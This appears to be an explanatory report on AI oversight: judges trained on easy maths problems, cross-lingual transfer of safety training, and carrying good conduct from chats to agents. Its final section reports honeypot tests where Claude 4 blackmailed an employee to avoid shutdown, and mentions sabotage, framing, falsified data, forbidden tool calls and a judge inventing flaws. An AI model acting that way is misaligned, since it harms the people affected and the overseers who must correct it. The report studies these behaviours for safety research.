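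In one set of tests, the solver wrote many solutions to each problem, and the judge's scores determined which answer was selected. Each solution's score was the product of the judge's probabilities for its steps, and the selected answer was the one whose solutions had the highest total score. One level 5 problem describes a robot that takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and asks how far it goes in 90 seconds. The wrong answer, 36 metres, appeared in 139 solutions, and the right answer, 10 metres, appeared in 99. The judge gave very low scores to solutions that mixed up hours and seconds, so the right answer had the higher total score, 23.7 to 11.3.

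With this method and 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% on 500 test problems. No model of that size exceeded 46.4% with a plain majority vote among 256 solutions, even after training on all five levels. The judge's advantage over a majority vote was larger on levels 4 and 5 than on the easier levels. But Sun and colleagues selected answers only with judges trained on easy problems, so these tests don't show how much better a judge trained on every level would have been.

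In the other set of tests, the judge supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. All the 7-billion-parameter models in this table started from the same supervised training on levels 1 to 3:

| Reward in reinforcement learning | Levels 1–3 (%) | Levels 4–5 (%) | All (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Answer checks on levels 1–3 | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| Answer checks on all levels | 50.8 | 13.4 | 31.2 |
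| Easy-trained judge on all levels, answer checks on levels 1–3 | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

Training with the easy-trained judge gave a higher score than training on correct answers to problems of every level (34.0% against 31.2%). The margin is small, at 14 problems out of 500 overall and about seven out of 262 on levels 4 and 5. The judge also did better with a second set of training data (29.4% against 25.6%).

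It is also unclear whether the judge helped by scoring hard problems. With a different training method, which learns from pairs of better and worse solutions, the model trained with the judge scored the same 34.0% when it practised only on levels 1 to 3. Adding levels 4 and 5 lowered the score to 29.2%. The benefit may therefore come from scoring individual steps, even on easy problems.

Sun and colleagues conclude that judges generalize to hard problems better than solvers do, but their solvers also generalized well. After supervised training on easy problems alone, a model scored 12.2% on levels 4 and 5 with one dataset and 14.9% with the other, compared with 9.9% and 13.7% after training on all levels. The experiment is good evidence that a judge trained on easy problems can be useful on harder ones, but weak evidence that a solver trained on easy problems can't be.

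### Why a judge might carry over

A hard problem often needs more steps than an easy one, but many of the steps are the same kind. For example, converting seconds to hours is no harder in a level 5 problem than in a level 2 problem. A judge that has learned to check steps can apply that skill to a long solution, whereas a solver has to find the whole sequence. Sun and colleagues found some evidence that judges learn to check steps. They trained one judge only on whether the final answer was right, and its verdicts still agreed more closely with those of a step-by-step judge than with the correctness of the final answers.

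There are also formal arguments that judging is easier. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of operations in sequence in a single pass. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that checking a long logical deduction fits within this limit, because the model can check all the steps at once, but that producing the deduction belongs to a much harder class of problems. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that one kind of judge can separate right answers from wrong ones even if training raises the probability of right answers by only a fixed factor. If a model finds the right answer once in a million attempts, it will still almost always fail after training triples that rate, but it could be an accurate judge.

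*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and judges, and found that better solvers were generally better judges. On harder problems, judges rejected correct answers more often, but their ability to spot wrong ones showed no clear trend. Stronger solvers also made mistakes that were harder to spot. If an overseer uses a judge to train a solver, the judge's task will therefore probably get harder as the solver improves.

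### Later tests of trained judges

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, tested a larger jump in difficulty. They trained a 9-billion-parameter judge on grade-school word problems and had it write out its reasoning before each verdict. The judge then chose among 32 solutions that Gemini 1.0 Pro had written for each competition problem. Accuracy was 44.6%, compared with 28% for a single attempt. Any sensible vote among 32 solutions would produce some of that gain, but the judge also beat a majority vote.

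*ProcessBench* seems at first to contradict these results. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts mark the first mistake, if any, in each of 3,400 solutions, then tested whether judges could find it. They scored each judge by the harmonic mean of its accuracies on faulty and correct solutions. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on human step labels for MATH problems scored 62.6 on MATH but only 44.3 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The researchers conclude that existing judges typically fail to generalize to harder mathematics.

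But a lower score on a harder test doesn't show that transfer failed. Before training, the model used to build this judge scored 25.7 on MATH and 12.7 on Omni-MATH when simply prompted to find mistakes. Training added 36.9 points on MATH and 31.6 on Omni-MATH, so about 86% of the gain carried over. The comparison is rough, since the prompted model wrote critiques and the trained one gave scores, but it suggests that the judge transferred well.

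Another judge derived from Qwen2.5-Math, Skywork-PRM-7B, did much worse, scoring 53.6 on MATH and 21.0 on Omni-MATH. Its gain over the same baseline fell from 27.9 points on MATH to 8.3 on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues suspect that automatic step labels are one reason many judges generalize poorly. A common method labels a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer, but a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found mistakes in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for Omni-MATH problems.

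Results from 2025 are also mixed. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) was trained only on MATH and beat a Skywork judge of the same size on both sets of olympiad problems. But the Skywork judge was easy to beat, scoring only about 19 on each set. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists a judge trained on about 1.5 million samples that scored 77.6 on MATH and 66.3 on Omni-MATH. Its score fell less than that of the judge trained on human labels, which had 264,000 samples. The extra data or harder training problems could explain the smaller fall. These results support the view that judges trained on easy problems are useful, but none repeats the comparison with a solver trained on the same answers.

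### Training one model to solve or to judge

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly compared training a solver with training a judge. They trained two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy only for solving the problems and the other only for judging its own answers.

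For judge training, the model attempted each problem eight times, and a program compared every attempt with the reference answer. The researchers dropped problems on which all eight attempts were wrong, then chose equal numbers of right and wrong attempts from a variety of problems. The model had to say whether each attempt was correct. They measured solving as average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and judging on solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

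| Parameters | Solving after solver training (%) | Solving after judge training (%) | Change in judging after solver training (pp) | Change in judging after judge training (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | +0.37 | +16.73 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | −4.63 | +5.87 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | +4.38 | +5.04 |

Judge training and solver training gave similar average solving accuracy at every model size, and the differences are too small to show which is better, given how much scores can vary between seeds. Differences on individual benchmarks were larger. At 7 billion parameters, the judge-trained model was 3.8 points better on one benchmark and 6.4 points worse on another. It used about 1,150 tokens per answer, compared with about 4,460 for the solver-trained model.

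The main comparison has no untrained baseline, so similar final scores do not prove that judge training improved solving. A separate test of the smallest model includes that baseline and uses a majority vote among 32 answers. On MATH500, a standard set of 500 MATH problems, accuracy was 52.2% before training, 54.2% after solver training and 55.2% after judge training. Judge training also gave the larger gain on two other benchmarks. On a fourth, it left the score unchanged, while solver training lowered it. At this size, judge training seems to improve solving, but neither kind of training helps much.

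The abstract emphasises that learning to solve does not bring a corresponding improvement in judging. That is clearly true of the smallest model, where solver training produced only 2% of the improvement that judge training did. In the 3-billion-parameter model, solver training made judging worse. But the asymmetry nearly disappears on this test in the 7-billion-parameter model, where solver training produced 87% of the improvement that judge training did, a difference of only 0.66 points. The graph that Chen and colleagues use to show a lasting asymmetry comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter model judging its own answers.

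One possible explanation is that a capable model can judge an answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results, so anything that improves its solving also improves its judging. The correlation that Zhou and colleagues found between the two abilities fits this explanation. If so, the asymmetry would depend on the kind of judging, because solving a problem again shows whether a final answer is right but not whether each step of a proof is valid.

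*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) supports this distinction in a much larger system. It reports that models rewarded for correct final answers became very good at competitions that mark only the answer, yet often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. To train a proof judge, the researchers had mathematicians score proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded the model for predicting the score. A judge could earn full reward by giving the right score and inventing a flaw to justify it, so they trained a second judge to check whether the flaws were real. Adding the second judge's verdicts to the reward raised the average quality of the first judge's analyses, as rated by the second judge, from 0.85 to 0.96, without making the first judge's scores less accurate.

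Learning to judge may help with solving because a model can then notice its own mistakes while it works. Chen and colleagues gave models partly finished solutions with planted errors, and the judge-trained model recovered from the errors more often than the solver-trained one. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a similar benefit in supervised training. Models that learned to critique flawed answers did 4–10% better on six mathematics tests than models that learned to imitate correct answers. But GPT-4o wrote the training critiques, so those models also received information that correct answers alone do not contain.

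### How often the model has seen a fact

The gap between producing and recognizing an answer can also arise without judge training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The training data stated each fact in ten ways and contained no questions. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to produce the answer ("What is the cure?") and to recognize it ("Is this the cure?").

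Every model learned to recognize the facts before it could produce them. More training passes closed this gap in all but one small model, which still had a gap when training ended. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, the gap reopened because the models' ability to produce the answers declined quickly, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly. The training loss didn't show when the gap opened or closed, so an overseer has to test both abilities.

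Deployed models show the same pattern. GPT 5.4 gave the correct score of a 2013 basketball game 50% of the time. When asked whether a proposed score was right, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time, an average of 84%. Guessing yes or no would be right half the time, so comparing 84% with 50% exaggerates the gap. If the model could judge a share k of the scores correctly and guessed the rest, its average would be k + (1 − k)/2, and 84% implies that k is 68%, still well above 50%. The model was good at both recalling and checking recent share prices, which appear in many sources, and poor at both for old lottery numbers.

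A bank's assistant may recognize a rarely mentioned rule without being able to state it, but both recognize and state a common one. A single measurement of the gap between judging and solving would not apply to both rules.

Updates cause a different problem. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on new answers to old questions, the models produced the new answers but still accepted the old ones as correct as well. If the bank lowers its approval limit from £10,000 to £5,000, a model trained on the new rule might state it correctly and still approve of an action that follows the old one. The researchers point out that nothing in the new data marked the old answers as wrong. An overseer training a judge on a changed policy should include examples that mark the old rule as wrong, and should test whether the judge rejects that rule.

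### Using the labels for both

If the overseer has trusted answers to use as labels, training on both tasks is probably best. When Chen and colleagues alternated between solver and judge training, average solving accuracy rose to 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes, higher in each case than with solver training alone. Mixing the two tasks within each training step gave lower accuracies of 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2%. Zhang and colleagues also found that each task helped the other in supervised training, although adding too many worked solutions made the judge worse.

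A model can learn more from each label through judge training, but labels are still necessary. Chen and colleagues needed a reference answer for every training problem. A label was also useless for judge training when all eight attempts at the problem were wrong, so the hardest problems contributed least. All their experiments were in mathematics, where a program can compare answers with the reference answer. For the bank's complaints, a person might have to decide whether two differently worded decisions are equivalent.

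Training a judge explicitly matters most when the overseer wants to score answers that nobody can check by rule. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used a trained judge to reward a solver on such mathematics problems, and the solver scored 43.41%. Training on easily checked problems gave 39.63% with rule-based rewards and 41.18% with a judge's rewards, so both the judge and the harder-to-check problems seem to have helped.

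Before relying on a judge in this way, the overseer should test it on answers from the solver it will supervise, at the hardest level that has trusted labels. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, so results on another model's answers may be misleading. For the same reason, a judge from a different model family may be a better check.

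The overseer should also repeat the test as the solver improves, and retrain the judge on the solver's newer answers. *J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge and solver together for this purpose. Its judge's accuracy on a general benchmark rose slightly, from 92.61% to 93.95%. Shao and colleagues had their judge examine each new proof many times and used the second judge to confirm any reported flaws. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced all of the mathematicians' scores. The researchers checked that the labels agreed well with expert opinion, and an overseer who copies the method needs to keep enough expert labels to do the same.

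## Choosing the languages to train in

The labels used in safety training are usually in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets contained only English. English is a high-resource language, which means it has plenty of text, labelled data and qualified raters. A low-resource language is short of all three, even if many people speak it. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) notes that Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili each have less than 0.3% as many tokens as English in MADLAD-400, a large collection of web text.

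The common plan is to supervise in English and hope that good behaviour carries over to other languages. This costs less than supervising in every language, and it works if transfer from high-resource to low-resource languages is strong. If transfer is weak, the model behaves worst for users whose languages have the fewest raters, where bad behaviour is least likely to be noticed.

### Donors and recipients

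Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured transfer in both directions between 11 languages: English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Indonesian, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Bengali. They used nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and four multiple-choice benchmarks covering school science, everyday situations, common misconceptions and academic subjects. They fine-tuned each model on one benchmark in one language, then tested it on every benchmark in every language. The training sets had at most 300 examples and the test sets had 400. Each set contained the same questions in all 11 languages, so no test question could appear in the training data in another language. They ran every experiment with three seeds.

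Training on the same benchmark in a different language raised accuracy by 1.25 pp on average. That is about 62% of the gain from training in the target language itself, which implies that the latter gain was only about 2 pp. Accuracy rose in 66.4% of cases and fell by at least 1 pp in 7.1%. Training on a different benchmark in the same language was riskier. It raised accuracy by 0.81 pp on average and lowered it by at least 1 pp in 11.4% of cases.

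Dymkiewicz and colleagues then gave each language two scores. The donor score is the average gain in the other ten languages after training in this one. The recipient score is the average gain in this language after training in each of the other ten. Both cover only transfer within the same benchmark. These are the scores for six of the languages:

| Language | Donor score (pp) | Recipient score (pp) |
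| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1.53 | 1.30 |
| Spanish | 1.18 | 2.13 |
| Chinese | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Arabic | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Bengali | 0.97 | 0.60 |

Transfer from the Romance languages (Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese) averages 1.35 pp, and transfer to them averages 1.52 pp. For the two Indic languages, Hindi and Bengali, the averages are 0.97 pp and 0.72 pp, so the languages that most need transfer receive the least. English transfers to Bengali better than any other language does, but it raises Bengali by only 0.91 pp, compared with 2.41 pp for Spanish. The claim that transfer works from high-resource to low-resource languages is therefore only partly true. Training in English helps Bengali more than training in Bengali helps English (0.71 pp), but it helps languages that already have plenty of data much more than it helps Bengali.

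Choosing a better source language would not solve the problem, because on the academic benchmark, differences between target languages account for 52% of the variation in transfer, and differences between source languages account for only 14%. Transfer tends to be stronger between languages with similar sentence structure, but related languages are not always the best sources. Bengali is the best source for Hindi (1.09 percentage points), but transfer from Hindi to Bengali is only 0.67 points, less than from English or Chinese.

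All these effects are small. The difference between 0.91 and 0.71 pp is less than one question in a test of 400, and it would need its own confidence interval to count as an asymmetry. The average also depends heavily on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, where transfer between languages was 3.91 pp. The mean across the other three benchmarks is 0.36 pp. Training for TruthfulQA also differed from the others in covering the question text as well as the answer.

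Translation may have distorted the results too. Three of the four benchmarks were machine-translated, and on those the average gain was 1.43 pp, with harm in 2.3% of cases. On the academic benchmark, which people had translated or checked, the gain was 0.69 pp and the harm rate was 21.5%. Because this was the only such benchmark, its content could also explain the difference. The nine models barely agreed on which languages gained most from a given donor, but they agreed on broad tiers, such as Romance above Indic. An overseer can use the scores to guess which languages will be weak recipients, but not to choose between Spanish and Portuguese as a donor.

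### Larger gains, and a different direction

Reinforcement learning produced much larger effects in a study with a similar design. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, trained nine models with up to 8 billion parameters on logic, arithmetic and other puzzles that a program can generate and check. Each run lasted 500 steps and used prompts in one of 11 languages. The table gives average gains on new puzzles of the same types. The percentages compare each gain with the gain from training in the language of the test:

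| Language | Gain from training in it (pp) | Gain from training in English (pp) | Gain in English from training in it (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 27.5 | 22.7 (83%) | 24.0 (93%) |
| Bengali | 30.7 | 22.7 (74%) | 21.9 (85%) |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 18.9 (61%) | 20.8 (80%) |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 17.3 (54%) | 20.4 (79%) |

Training in English again works less well for the languages with less data. But here Swahili helps English more than English helps Swahili, the opposite of the assumption behind the common plan. The reward may explain this, because models earned extra credit for reasoning in English whatever the language of the prompt, and they did so in about 90% of their responses. A model trained on Swahili puzzles therefore practised both reading Swahili and reasoning in English, while a model trained on English puzzles got no practice with Swahili.

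Bengali gained as many points from English training as Spanish did, so it is not a weak recipient for every task. An overseer should measure a language's receptiveness on the behaviour in question rather than assume it is fixed.

Leaving English out had other drawbacks. Some Qwen3 models trained only on Swahili or Telugu became much worse at unfamiliar tasks with English content, and several models lost much of their skill at hard mathematics when the training data had no English prompts. Training on English alone mostly avoided these losses. Dobler and colleagues used one seed throughout, so individual results are uncertain, but they saw the losses in hard mathematics across many combinations of model and language.

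Other studies also find no general rule that English is the best source. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), reinforcement learning on German problems carried over to other languages better than reinforcement learning on English ones, but supervised training on non-English data showed no such advantage. Longpre and colleagues estimated how much each of 38 languages helps each of the others in pretraining. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another had almost no correlation with how much it was helped in return (−0.11). Pairs that share a family and a script, such as French and Spanish, helped each other about equally. English was among the five best sources for 19 of 30 target languages, more often than any other language, so it remains a reasonable first guess. They measured only 80 of the pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

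### Refusals and toxic language

Skill at puzzles and good conduct may not transfer in the same way. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) reported an encouraging early result on conduct. The researchers trained models to prefer the non-toxic text in each of about 24,600 English pairs. The models then continued provocative prompts in 17 languages, 25 times each. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% on average. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the chance fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. All the training was in English, so the experiment does not show whether training in Hindi would have worked as well.

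Krasnodębska and colleagues did test both directions, with refusals of harmful requests. They started from a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters that complied with most such requests, and trained a separate copy in each of 12 European languages. Each copy learned from 2,889 pairs of responses to prefer a refusal to an unsafe answer. They tested every copy on 1,400 requests per language, and automatic classifiers judged the responses. Four of the 12 languages show the pattern:

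| Training language | Unsafe in English (%) | Unsafe in Spanish (%) | Unsafe in Slovenian (%) | Unsafe in Latvian (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.7 | 73.5 | 58.2 | 53.9 |
| English | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Spanish | 6.6 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 23.8 |
| Slovenian | 18.2 | 8.5 | 1.6 | 18.9 |
| Latvian | 35.0 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 8.1 |

This is the best evidence for supervising in English. English training made the model slightly safer in Latvian than Latvian training did, while Latvian training reduced unsafe behaviour in English only 54% as much as English training did. English training may have transferred so well because the model had already learned to refuse before someone removed that behaviour, and the new training restored it. A wholly new rule could transfer less well.

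The result did not hold for a larger model. After English-only training, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to 0.05% of English requests, but to 19.8% of Slovenian and 13.5% of Slovak ones. Its average unsafe rate across six lower-resource languages was 9.1%. Training on all 12 languages, with 12 times as much data, cut that average to 0.8%. Training on six high-resource languages, with half as much data as the full set, left it at 5.2%, so the choice of languages probably mattered as well as the amount of data. For the smaller model, English-only training gave a lower average unsafe rate across all 12 languages (2.5%) than training on the full set (3.5%), so a trial on a small model could mislead an overseer about a large one.

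A model with a low unsafe rate can also have other problems. After English-only training, the smaller model often replied in the wrong language, and the share of replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The right answer in every training example was a refusal, so a model could score well by refusing harmless requests too. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, looked for this loss of helpfulness in four models with 27 to 72 billion parameters. They asked harmless questions that sound sensitive and compared each model with a version whose safety training had been largely undone. Safety training reduced helpfulness more in most of the five other languages than in English, and often gave users of those languages less protection as well.

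Released models still show the gap. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers to 375 translated ones across five languages (9.3%). Because the test is small, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a possible reason for the gap. In the models it studied, harmful prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the internal activity patterns associated with safety in English. The evidence is correlational, so it does not establish that this weak connection causes the unsafe answers.

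### Reward models

An overseer could also train a reward model in English and use it to score responses in other languages. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, compared this with training a reward model in the target language. They machine-translated 86,000 English preference examples into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained two 3-billion-parameter models on each version. On tests in those four languages, the English-trained reward models were 2.6 to 6.0 points more accurate on average than those trained in the test language. On Chinese chat, however, the English-trained models were 14.0 and 11.1 points less accurate.

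English may have done best partly because the other versions were translations, which may contain errors. Labels that native speakers write from scratch could do better. The main comparison also didn't include tests in English, so it does not show how well a reward model trained in Korean would work in English.

Transfer can fail completely when a language has very little data. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on pairs of safer and less safe responses in Indian languages. Its 8-billion-parameter model picked the safer response 54% of the time in Bodo, 48% in Manipuri and 44% in Santali, where guessing would give 50%. The paper counts Bengali and Hindi as high-resource, so "low-resource" covers a very wide range. It did not test whether training in these languages transfers to English. An overseer who used such a model to supply rewards in Santali would get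 a nearly random training signal, and more English labels of the same kind might not improve it.

### Dividing a labelling budget

Before buying any training labels, the overseer should pay native speakers to write or check a test set in every language that matters. These sets are the only way to find out which languages English supervision does not transfer to. They should include harmless requests, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.

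The next step is to train on a batch of labels in a strong donor language, usually English, and measure the gain in every language. The overseer then trains on a small batch of direct labels in each suspected weak recipient and compares the gains. If English labels produce nearly all of the gain that direct labels do, as they did for refusals in Latvian, the overseer can keep labelling in English. If they produce about half, as with Swahili puzzles, or leave the model no better than guessing, as in Santali, a large part of the remaining budget should go to direct labels.

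To decide on each further batch, the overseer can compare

value of a batch in language s = Σ w(t) · G(s→t)

for batches that cost the same. Here w(t) is the weight the overseer gives to language t, G(s→t) is the further gain in t from adding the batch in s, and the sum runs over all the languages. Suppose a bank has already trained on English complaints. Another 1,000 English labels would add 3 points in English and 2 in Swahili, while 500 Swahili labels at the same total price would add 1 point in English and 8 in Swahili. If the bank weights the two languages equally, the English batch is worth 2.5 points and the Swahili batch 4.5. If only a tenth of the weight is on Swahili, the values are 2.9 and 1.7, and English is the better purchase.

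*Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) uses a similar method. It estimates how performance in each target language grows with the number of labels in each source language, then spends the budget step by step on whichever labels help most. Later batches in the same language usually add less, so the gains need to be measured again as the budget is spent.

Weighting languages by their number of users can leave languages with few users unprotected. For serious harms, the bank should first set a minimum standard in every language and buy direct labels wherever the model falls short. Only then should it maximize the average.

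When there is no time to measure transfer, spreading the labels across languages is a better default than using only English ones. Dobler and colleagues also trained models on all 11 languages at once, for the same number of steps. Compared with English-only training, the average gain rose from 21.6 to 23.5 pp and the gain in Swahili rose from 17.3 to 20.7 pp, while the gain in English fell by only 2.1 pp. Older studies of smaller models found similar results. *On Efficiently Acquiring Annotations for Multilingual Models* (Moniz, Patra and Gormley, 2022) found that training one model jointly on several languages worked substantially better than training on a high-resource language and relying on transfer. In *Towards More Equitable Question Answering Systems* (2021), an even split across eight languages raised average performance and cut the gap between the best and worst languages from about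 30 points to under 12.

An even split is only a starting point, since Swahili gained 32.2 pp when it was the only training language. The overseer should give weak recipients more than an equal share, but keep some English to avoid the losses in hard mathematics. Machine translation can provide more data for the same budget. However, *On the Economics of Multilingual Few-shot Learning* (Ahuja, Choudhury and Dandapat, 2022) reports a case study in which, if translation cost anything, the cheapest way to reach the best performance included some human-created labels.

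The tests in every language are worth repeating after any further fine-tuning, even on harmless data in a single language. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that such training changed how often models complied with harmful requests, both in the training language and in English. For one small Gemma model, the compliance rate often doubled.

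## Choosing the situations in which good conduct is taught

A model may behave well in every language but only in conversation. Much safety training uses chats, in which a person makes a request and the model answers. The same model may later work as an agent, which receives a goal and tools, such as an email account or a payment system, and takes many steps without a person reading each one. An agent's conduct takes longer to check than a chat answer because the checker has to follow the whole series of actions. An overseer would therefore like to teach good conduct in conversation and have it carry over to agents.

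Good conduct in text-only settings often doesn't carry over to settings with tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models broke rules much more often when they had working tools, even on prompts they had refused in a text-only setting. Some responses contained both a written refusal and a forbidden tool call.

A model can also appear to behave well because it does nothing. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), the share of interactions without a forbidden tool call ranged from 21% to 80% across six models, but only from 11% to 24% when counting just the interactions in which the model used a tool. Claude used no tools in 74% of its interactions, compared with 7% for DeepSeek, which explains most of Claude's apparent advantage. An overseer who measures transfer from chats to agents should therefore also report results for the runs in which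 the model acts.

### Anthropic's diagnosis

Anthropic found this problem in its Claude 4 models through honeypot evaluations, which give a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, Claude 4 handled a company's email and sometimes blackmailed an employee after learning that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, consider three explanations for the misconduct. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident, other training might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had gaps. They favour the third, because nearly all the safety data at the time were chats without tools. Better safety data reduced the misconduct, and later reinforcement learning did not undo the improvement.

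This is good evidence that better safety data can fix the problem. It is weaker evidence that the missing tools caused the problem, since nobody retrained Claude 4 on the same safety data in agent form. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good conduct was partly tied to the Claude character.

### Demonstrations, reasons and advice

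Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the tests. The training data was about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens), and the assistant declined the unethical option in all of them. The average rate of misconduct on three honeypot evaluations (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new responses by giving the model an extra instruction, such as to oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to people, which they removed before training. The new responses reached the same decisions but discussed the ethics more. In one, the assistant explains that altering performance data would falsify records, then plans to finish its assigned work and object to the unfair measure through proper channels. Training on these responses cut misconduct to about 3%, and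 training on a larger set of 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

In the most efficient data, the "difficult advice" set, the user, not the assistant, faces the dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to do more without human approval. The assistant asks what went wrong when an earlier automated defence cut off 47,000 customers, suggests faster ways to get approval, and leaves the threshold for human approval to the people responsible for the grid. Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypot-like data.

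| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct on honeypot evaluations (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22 |
| Honeypot-like scenarios, good conduct only (30 million tokens) | 15 |
| Honeypot-like scenarios, with ethical reasons (about 30 million tokens) | 3 |
| Honeypot-like scenarios, with ethical reasons (85 million tokens) | 1 |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting of responses | 19 |
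| Advice to users, full procedure (3 million tokens) | 1 |

In a broader automated assessment of misconduct, the advice-trained model also did better than both models trained on honeypot-like scenarios with reasons. Training on scenarios close to the test can thus remove a warning sign without preventing much of the misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the honeypot-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. It still misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training, although the two models differ in other ways.

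### Does advice transfer in only one direction?

These results might suggest that training on advice improves agents, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether training on agent scenarios improves advice. The broader assessment covers many kinds of misconduct, so a weak result on it is little evidence about advice in particular.

A proper test would train one copy of a model on advice and another on agent scenarios, with the same number of tokens and the same procedure for writing the responses, and then test each copy on both kinds of task. The requests for advice would have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement.

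The quality of the responses explains much of the advice set's success. In the last step of the procedure, Claude compared each response with the relevant part of its constitution, a document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this step, the advice lowered misconduct by only 3 points, to 19%, instead of by 21 points. Leaving out the step that improved the users' questions made hardly any difference, with misconduct at 2%.

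Even the weaker advice responses came from a model with an extra instruction to follow the constitution. Honeypot-like data written with a comparable instruction reduced misconduct to 3%. So in the available comparison where response quality is closest to equal, the honeypot-like scenarios did better, though probably with about ten times as many tokens. Kutasov and colleagues do not report rewriting the honeypot responses in the same way. Their results support the narrower conclusion that excellent responses in situations unlike the honeypots can reduce misconduct more than mediocre responses in honeypot-like ones.

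The old safety data and the advice set both consisted of chats, so the conversational format was not the obstacle either. Many of Anthropic's older training chats contained a harmful request that the model should refuse. In the advice set, as in a honeypot evaluation, someone has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a rule. This shared dilemma may have mattered more than the difference in format, but no experiment has separated the two.

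### Teaching a character through documents

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what pretraining taught it about AI, including science fiction about AI that turns on people. They therefore trained models on synthetic documents before teaching them to chat. Some were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution. Others were stories in which AI characters behave well and the narration explains their reasons. The stories did not focus on blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

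Training on a large set of documents that emphasized stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The starting models and tests differed from those used for advice, so these figures do not show that documents work less well than advice. Adding more documents kept helping up to 350 million tokens, and the benefit remained after later reinforcement learning.

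Documents taught the facts of the constitution better than the same content rewritten as questions and answers. The order in which documents state each rule also matters. But the model answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself, so it had not fully adopted the character described in the documents.

### Why uniform data stay narrow

If none of the safety examples includes tools, a model could learn either "behave well" or "behave well when there are no tools", since both rules fit the data perfectly. Which one it learns then depends on which was already easier for the model to learn. Adding more examples without tools does not help, but even a small share of examples with tools would count against the conditional rule.

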